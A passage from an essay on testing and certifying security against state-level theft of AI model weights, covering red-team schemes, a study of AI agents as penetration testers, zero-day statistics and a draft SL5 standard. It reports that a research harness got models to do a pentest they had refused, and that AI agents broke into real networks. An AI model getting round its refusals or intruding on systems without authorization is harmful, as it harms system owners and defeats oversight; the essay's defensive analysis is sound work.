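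The 13 tests don't provide a rate of resistance because the regulators didn't publish how many teams reached their targets, how often they needed a leg-up, or how many tactics they tried without success. A team that succeeded with 36 tactics might still have failed to alter any payments.

### Starting inside the network

Some tests skip the break-in and start with a login or a foothold inside the network, as CISA's second attempt at the water utility did. The Bank of England recommends simulating insiders and compromised suppliers because defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge.

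These tests measure part of the attacker's chance of success:

P(reaches the target) = P(gets in) × P(reaches the target, once in).

Suppose a criminal group has a 30% chance of getting into a company and, once inside, a 50% chance of reaching its secrets. Its overall chance is 15%. A state that can bribe an employee or use a zero-day may be almost certain to get in, so its overall chance is close to 50%. If testers starting from outside cannot get past the login page, the company learns nothing about the chance of reaching its secrets from inside. A test that starts inside measures that chance directly, but not how hard it is to get in.

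If the testers in a threat-led test reached the payment system only after a leg-up, they have shown what an attacker could do from that point. TIBER-EU requires testers to log every leg-up, and readers of the report should look for them.

An AI developer could give testers an ordinary researcher's laptop and login, and ask them to copy out a dummy file as large as its model weights. This single exercise would test the limits on outgoing data, the alerts, and the people who respond to them. TIBER-EU tells institutions to forbid their testers from bribing or threatening staff, but the testers can lawfully simulate the access that a bribe would buy.

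### Bug bounties and NIST's enhanced requirements

Bug bounties run all year and attract people with different skills, so they can find flaws that one team would miss. But the company usually can't tell how hard anyone tried. If nobody reports a serious flaw for a year, the system may be strong, or the best researchers may have been working on something better paid. A bounty of $20,000 is unlikely to tempt someone who could sell the same flaw for $500,000, the figure RAND used for a serious browser zero-day. Most programmes also forbid tricking staff and disrupting services. A bounty therefore measures roughly how hard it is to find a flaw that someone will report at that price and under those rules.

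The US standards agency NIST wrote the enhanced security requirements in SP 800-172 with advanced persistent threats in mind. Federal agencies can include them in contracts when a contractor holds sensitive but unclassified information. The 2021 edition has 35 requirements, including two-person approval for critical operations, searches for intruders who are already inside, and regular penetration tests by experts.

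A company that meets all 35 enhanced requirements should be much harder to steal from than one that meets only the ordinary ones. But assessors following the accompanying guide, SP 800-172A, examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms one requirement at a time. They can confirm that two people must approve a transfer and that penetration tests take place as often as the organisation has decided. These checks show that measures chosen to resist a state exist and operate, but not that a state would fail. A company could satisfy the penetration testing requirement even if the testers broke in.

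### AI systems as testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, with its permission. The networks had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and a student's login, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers scored the flaws the participants found by severity and by how hard they were to find and exploit.

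The best agent was a version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which one AI model supervises others that work in parallel. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. Another version also reported 11, but only six were real, and it scored around the middle of the group. Most of the older agents did worse than most of the professionals. Two systems refused the task, but ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to do it, so defenders can't count on a model refusing to help an attacker.

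All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access, even though the university scanned for known flaws every month, set deadlines for fixing them and had strict patching rules. Those practices are fairly close to the traditional FedRAMP approach.

Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, but nobody found more than 13. Two flaws appeared in most people's reports, while most of the others were found by only one or two people. A company that hires one tester and fixes every flaw that tester reports should expect a different tester to find more.

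The study has several weaknesses. Lin and colleagues designed both the winning agent and the scoring system. They reported one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS, so a rerun might change the ranking. The university's IT staff knew about the test and watched the agents' activity, so the study didn't test whether defenders would notice an attack. The university didn't require intrusion detection on systems it considered low-risk. A bank or AI developer should be harder to attack.

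The models in the study are also more than a year old. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face in three days, which suggests the study understates what AI agents can do now.

Simulated networks avoid some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses them to measure how far an AI model can get in an attack. Researchers can reset the network and let a model try again, which they can't do with a live bank's network. Simulated networks are less realistic, though, because they may lack employees who fall for phishing emails or investigate an odd login.

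### What cheap attacks do to a yearly test

Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, though the version that came second may have cost a different amount. At $18 an hour, a ten-hour attempt costs $180, and an attacker could run one every day for about $66,000 a year. RAND's OC3 attackers, such as criminal groups, have up to $1 million to spend.

Most of these attempts would probably repeat earlier ones and find nothing. But companies change their systems all the time. If an engineer exposes a server in March, an attacker who tries every day can find it the next day, while a company that tests itself every December may not find it for nine months.

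Test results also go out of date because attackers improve. If a company survived an attack by the best AI agents of 2025 and then changed nothing, that result would be weak evidence of resistance by the end of 2026, because newer agents are more capable. An auditor can reasonably ask whether controls have changed since the last report, but whether an attack test is still valid also depends on how much attackers have improved.

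Defenders can use the same cheap agents, with the advantage that they can give the agents a full inventory and an insider's login. They could reasonably run agents after every major change and keep the expensive human teams for covert tests every year or two. The agents need supervision, though. In the university study, a researcher watched them at all times and could stop them, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. The $18 presumably doesn't cover either person's time. Someone also has to check the agents' reports for false findings.

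### Three failed attempts

Suppose three independent teams attack a company and all of them fail. The earlier formula for a clean sample of accounts, with three attempts in place of 25 accounts, gives the highest chance of success, p, that such teams could still have at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three failed attacks can't rule out a success rate as high as 63%. Commissioning 60 attacks that each last three months is impractical, whereas an auditor can check 60 accounts in an afternoon.

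| Failed attempts in a row | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at one test every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 years |
| 3 | 63% | 9 years |
| 5 | 45% | 15 years |
| 10 | 26% | 30 years |
| 59 | 5% | 177 years |

The 63% is a worst case, not the best estimate. Someone who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now estimate about 20%. A company with good audits and strong monitoring might deserve a lower figure. But even at 20%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

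Successful attacks are much more informative than failed ones. If one team steals the dummy weights, the company knows that a route exists and roughly what it takes to use it, without any statistical analysis.

The calculation also applies only to attackers with the same skill, budget and rules as the teams. Five testers working for 12 weeks put in a little over one person-year. An OC4 operation has 100 specialists working for a year, which is almost 90 times as much work. It can also threaten employees, intercept communications and buy expensive zero-days. CBEST teams copy the methods of states but have far fewer resources, so the testers' opinion about what they could have done with more time is very important, although it is an informed judgement and not a measurement.

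The attempts must also be independent. Three teams that use the same tools and start from the same public website may all miss the same route, so their failures are weaker evidence of resistance than three independent failures. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between CBEST tests, partly to get different methods. Starting one team outside, one with an employee's login and one at a supplier would be better still.

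### Combining the methods

A regulator that wanted to protect model weights could use attestation, monitoring and attack tests together, because each can make the others more useful. An attestation audit could establish where every copy of the weights is and who can read it, which would stop the developer from offering its best-protected copy for the attack test. Monitoring could detect a change to a copy or a permission and trigger a new test before the next scheduled one.

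The company should then use the results of the attack to improve its cheaper checks. If a red team had found the backup account in the earlier example before the thief did, the company could have secured it, written a program to look for similar accounts every day, and asked its auditor to test how it manages them. If it only secured that one account, similar ones could remain for the next red team or thief to find.

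The regulator should decide what kind of attacker the testers imitate. It should also agree the scope and see the report, as the Bank of England does. It could publish anonymised results, preferably including how many teams reached their target, which would be more useful than a count of tactics. TIBER-EU already allows for use outside finance, so an AI regulator wouldn't need to invent a method. It would have more trouble finding testers who could imitate a state, and might need help from its country's intelligence agencies.

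Buyers have less power, and a sensible company won't give customers the details of its weaknesses. But a buyer can ask when a supplier's last attack test took place, who chose the target, where the team started, how long it had, whether it reached the target, whether anyone noticed, and whether someone retested the repairs. The supplier can answer these questions without revealing technical details. If it reports that the team failed, the buyer should ask how hard the team tried. If the team succeeded and a later team couldn't repeat the attack, that may be more reassuring than a clean report from a weak test.

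Britain's related STAR-FS scheme extends threat-led testing to a wider range of financial firms, and the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) encourages them to include it in their "testing and assurance strategy". Few buyers can arrange such testing for hundreds of suppliers. A SOC 2 report is enough for a supplier that handles office lunch orders, and a buyer should save harder questions for the few suppliers whose breach it couldn't recover from.

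## Can resistance to the strongest attackers be certified at all?

An attack test records how far one team got. Certifying resistance means making a claim about attackers who haven't tried yet, including the best that a state can send. Sceptics doubt that anyone could support such a claim, because a year without a break-in proves little, the best attackers' methods are secret, a state can read the certificate and choose a route it doesn't cover, and few testers have a state's resources. These objections rule out a guarantee that the strongest attackers would fail, which is what buyers would most like to have, but they don't rule out every certificate.

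### What a year without a break-in proves

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the premise that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet.

Herley argues that one successful attack refutes the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure or that some measure is necessary. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. Anyone who thinks that an attacker will guess it can always answer that it hasn't happened yet.

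A certificate of resistance claims that a system's defences are sufficient, so in principle a successful attack would refute it. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, and a state that steals them has good reason to keep the theft secret. The certificate could be false for years without anyone finding out.

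The other difficulty is vague wording. Herley warns that a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague for anyone to establish whether it was met. RAND's definition of SL5 has a similar problem, because it requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop "most" top-priority operations. After a theft, the developer could still say that most other such operations would have failed.

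Herley's remedy is to state the conditions and time interval that a security claim covers. A developer might claim that between January and June 2027, a team of 20 people with $2 million and one employee's login will not steal a copy of the weights. A hired team could refute this by succeeding before the end of June. If no team tries, the claim remains untested, and even if three attempts fail, the success rate could still be high.

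Herley also predicts that defences will pile up, since new attacks can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. RAND's benchmarks show signs of this. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which measures mattered most. A certifier who required every measure on the SL5 list could not tell the developer which ones were safe to drop.

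### Flaws that only the attacker knows

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied how long zero-day flaws stay secret, using data on more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) from 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days. Once a researcher had found an exploitable flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

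Other estimates are much shorter. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had provided a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, put the average lifespan at about one year. Exploits from outside suppliers in Ablon and Bogart's data lasted 1.4 years on average.

The disagreement matters less for certification than it might seem. Suppose a state holds ten zero-days that would work against a certified company, and each has a constant chance of coming to light, independently of the others. The share still secret after t years, if the average life is L years, is

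e^(−t/L).

If a state starts the year with ten secret vulnerabilities that last 6.9 years on average, about 87% will still be secret a year later, so it will have eight or nine left. If they last one year on average, 37% will still be secret, and the chance that all ten have come to light is only about 1%. On either estimate, the state would almost certainly still have a way in when a yearly certificate expired.

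Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small, may be unusual, and measures how often flaws become public. A certifier would also want to know how often two secret teams find the same flaw. If that is rare, testers who use their own zero-days will learn little about which flaws a foreign state holds.

A certifier doesn't need to know which flaws the state knows about, however, if the testers start with control of any one machine. Ablon and Bogart similarly advise defenders to assume that an attacker is already inside. Secrecy therefore prevents a certifier from ruling out unknown flaws, but not from certifying that a single flaw isn't enough for an attacker to succeed.

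A state may have many more than one zero-day. RAND points out that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against an attacker with two, and its SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer has about a 0.4% chance of getting through all eight, but at 90% per layer the chance rises to 43%. Nobody has measured which per-layer figure is closer for a top state operation. The layers may also not be independent, since one administrator might be able to switch off three of them.

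### Choosing the route that nobody tested

A state can also use the certificate to find attacks it doesn't cover. If it covers only attacks over the network, the state can bribe an employee. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. The certifier can't hide the scope, because buyers need to know what the certificate covers.

Herley notes, however, that changing methods usually burdens attackers, and that realistic assumptions about this burden make it useful to reason about probabilities. A state that planned to copy a file from abroad but has to send people into a building instead runs a greater risk of exposure. A certifier could reasonably vouch that a defence forces the state to make this change, even if the state might still succeed.

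The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued in 2006 that the strength of software is very hard to measure. Laboratories rate safes by how long they hold out against particular tools, and a slightly thicker wall takes slightly longer to cut. Software is brittle, because a single overlooked bug may let the attacker through at once, and a second layer of software may have the same kind of bug. Bellovin thought it might be possible to estimate how likely a program is to contain a flaw, but not how strong it is.

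Some defences for model weights are more like the safe. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hardware should cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow a thief even if nobody noticed the theft. For a 1-terabyte file to take five years to copy out, the cap has to be about 51 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A tester can measure the cap directly, and it would still limit a thief with 50 zero-days on the servers behind it.

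The certifier could certify resistance only to theft over the network, and only if the cap applied to all sites combined. If ten sites each held a copy under a separate cap, a thief who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in six months. The cap would also allow only about 1,600 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for internal research but not for a public chat service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence with little disruption to legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

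### How a smart card earns its rating

Certificates of resistance already exist for products. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates them by "attack potential", the effort that an attacker would need. Testers look for attacks that work and give each one points for five factors. These are the ranges in the general method:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
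|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical design secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built tools: 9 |

The successful attack with the lowest point total determines a product's rating. Suppose one expert (6 points) can break a product within a month (4), using public documents (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 15, so the product resists only "enhanced-basic" attackers. If the attack also required sensitive design information (7), the total would be 22 and the product would resist "moderate" attackers. A product resists "high" attackers if every attack the testers can find needs at least 25 points.

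Unlike a SOC 2 opinion, this kind of claim specifies an attacker. But the top grade is far below the level of the strongest attackers. One expert working for more than six months with public information and ordinary tools already scores 25. Smart cards have a stricter table, in which the top grade needs 31 points, but even that is far below an OC5 operation, which involves 1,000 specialists working for several years.

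The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act similarly defines three levels of assurance for certificates, and "high" is for risks from attackers with significant skills and resources. Under Article 52, an evaluation at that level must include "an assessment of their resistance to skilled attackers, using penetration testing". The EU's first certification scheme, which covers IT products, is based on the Common Criteria. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Act and extending certification to an organisation's overall security.

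A smart card suits this kind of test. The maker produces millions of identical cards, so a laboratory can destroy hundreds of them while learning how to open one. The card has few connections to the outside, its design is fixed, and it protects a small amount of secret data. The tester also has the same physical access to the card as a thief would.

A company with thousands of staff and machines has none of these advantages. It exists in only one copy, which must keep working during the test. Its software and staff may change before the laboratory finishes its report. Its defences depend on whether a tired employee believes a phone call, and no laboratory can lawfully find out what bribe that employee would accept. A rating for the company would also have to cover the easiest of a huge number of attack routes.

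Even for smart cards, the rating doesn't guarantee resistance. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab published a way to extract secret keys from widely used Infineon security chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, even though the laboratories testing the same library had the right equipment and access to the design. An attacker needed physical access to the device for a while, which limited the damage.

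### What SL5 would require

One way around the difficulty is to make the part that needs protecting more like a smart card. RAND recommended developing devices that run AI models but are otherwise similar to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Its benchmark also calls for a completely isolated network, mathematical verification of critical hardware, and very few trusted suppliers. RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to do all of this.

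Thiergart and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security staff from AI companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves many others to later versions.

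The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each within a single site and on a network with no outside connections. Enclaves would run only tested and cryptographically signed software. Buildings and equipment racks would have shielding against signals that leak from electronics. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs. Data travelling between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data.

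Each of these measures gives an attacker fewer routes. An assessor could check most of them one by one, as in an ordinary audit, because the draft builds on the same government catalogue of controls as FedRAMP. So far, the draft includes little on testing the measures with simulated attacks to see whether they would resist a state. It includes the catalogue's requirement to test whether data can be smuggled out, but lets the organisation decide how often. It also does not specify how fast data may leave an enclave.

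The draft is weakest on who would do the checking. It adopts many of the rules for government rooms that hold highly classified material. A government accredits its own rooms, but under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would be the accreditor. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". It would be less independent than SOC 2, which at least requires the company to hire an outside auditor.

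They also say that vetting staff is inherently limited when a private company does it. They do not know whether a long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

Most leading AI companies were far from SL5 when the work began. In the conference talk *Security*, Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Companies have had more than a year to improve since then.

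### Could intelligence agencies certify it?

If private testers lack a state's resources, a state could do the testing. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA. Testers would use zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and insiders' logins, and owners would fix critical findings quickly. The proposal also includes government-owned data centres, run in partnership with companies, that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

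This would deal with several of the sceptics' objections. The agencies know how state operations work because they run them, and they could try routes that a commercial team may not use. Four tests a year would produce evidence 12 times as fast as the EU's three-year cycle for banks. But even if the attackers failed in ten straight tests over two and a half years, their true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, and that limit holds only if the system and the attackers' abilities stayed roughly the same.

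However, the agencies would have a reason to keep their best tools out of the test. RAND notes that using a zero-day risks exposing it, and the same flaw may be valuable for spying abroad. A developer that passed might therefore have resisted only the agency's lesser tools. If the agency did break in with a secret flaw, it would have to decide whether to tell the developer. According to RAND, reports indicate that the NSA knew about the Windows flaw behind the EternalBlue exploit for years before the public did. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use.

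Secrecy would also keep outside experts from checking whether the testers had tried hard, started from a realistic position or missed an obvious route. Buyers in other countries might see the certifier itself as a likely intruder. And a US agency can imitate only the methods it knows other states use. China, for example, requires people to report zero-days to the government before they tell the company responsible, so it probably knows of flaws that no American tester does.

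An agency could answer the questions a buyer should ask about any attack test, such as where the team started and whether it reached its target, without revealing its methods. Testers from an allied country might reassure some foreign buyers. The agency's judgement would be useful to buyers who trust it, like a doctor's opinion without the medical records.

### What a certifier could sign

The most practical option is a certificate that covers a specified type of attacker and period. It might certify that in March 2027, a team of 20 with six months, $5 million, an employee's login and control of one server failed to remove a dummy file. This is a fact about the past, and anyone can compare the team with the attackers they worry about. The certificate would need an early expiry date.

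Testing by simulated attack works best for the criminals and insiders in OC3, whom a good team can imitate fairly closely. It might also cover some OC4 operations if an intelligence agency helped. It can't cover OC5, since nobody could realistically stage a test on that scale.

For stronger attackers, a developer could publish an argued case. Engineers use such cases for dangerous systems that they can't test to destruction. The developer would state why a theft should fail, what each step assumes, and how someone could show the assumption to be false. Part of a case built on the draft SL5 standard might look like this:

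| Claim | Main assumption | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy would take years to leave over the network | The hardware cap works at every site | A dummy file leaves faster than the cap allows |
| No single employee can remove a copy | The two people needed for access don't collude | A tester with one person's help walks out with a drive |
| The AI chips run only approved code | The chip maker's signing key is still secret | Unapproved code runs on a chip |

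An outside reviewer, ideally an intelligence agency, should attack the assumptions one at a time, which is much cheaper than imitating a whole OC5 operation. If one failed, the case would lapse until the developer repaired it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a similar approach, holding that claims of security should evolve through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do when an experiment contradicts them.

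An argued case depends heavily on who picks the assumptions. Herley points out that a successful attack exposes a mistaken assumption about what attackers cannot do, but nothing exposes a mistaken assumption about what they can do. A developer that underestimates a state may therefore learn of its error only by noticing a theft, while one that overestimates a state will never learn that it wasted money. There is also no agreed way to judge such a case. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* found no consensus on what a science of security should look like.

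The remaining option is not to certify resistance to the strongest attackers. If the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation are right, any such certificate would be false. Not certifying would also avoid repeating the misuse of SAS 70, which companies advertised as proof of security although it was never meant to provide that. An "SL5 certified" label would invite the same misuse, and governments would be among the buyers who misread it.

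Refusing to certify also has a drawback, because developers would have less to show for expensive defences. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fall behind competitors if they alone invest heavily in security. But a government could require the defences, or pay for them, without certifying that they will work. It could also make developers submit a case for why their defences would work and open their systems to its testers. That seems better for OC5 than a certificate, at least until someone can explain what evidence would justify revoking one.
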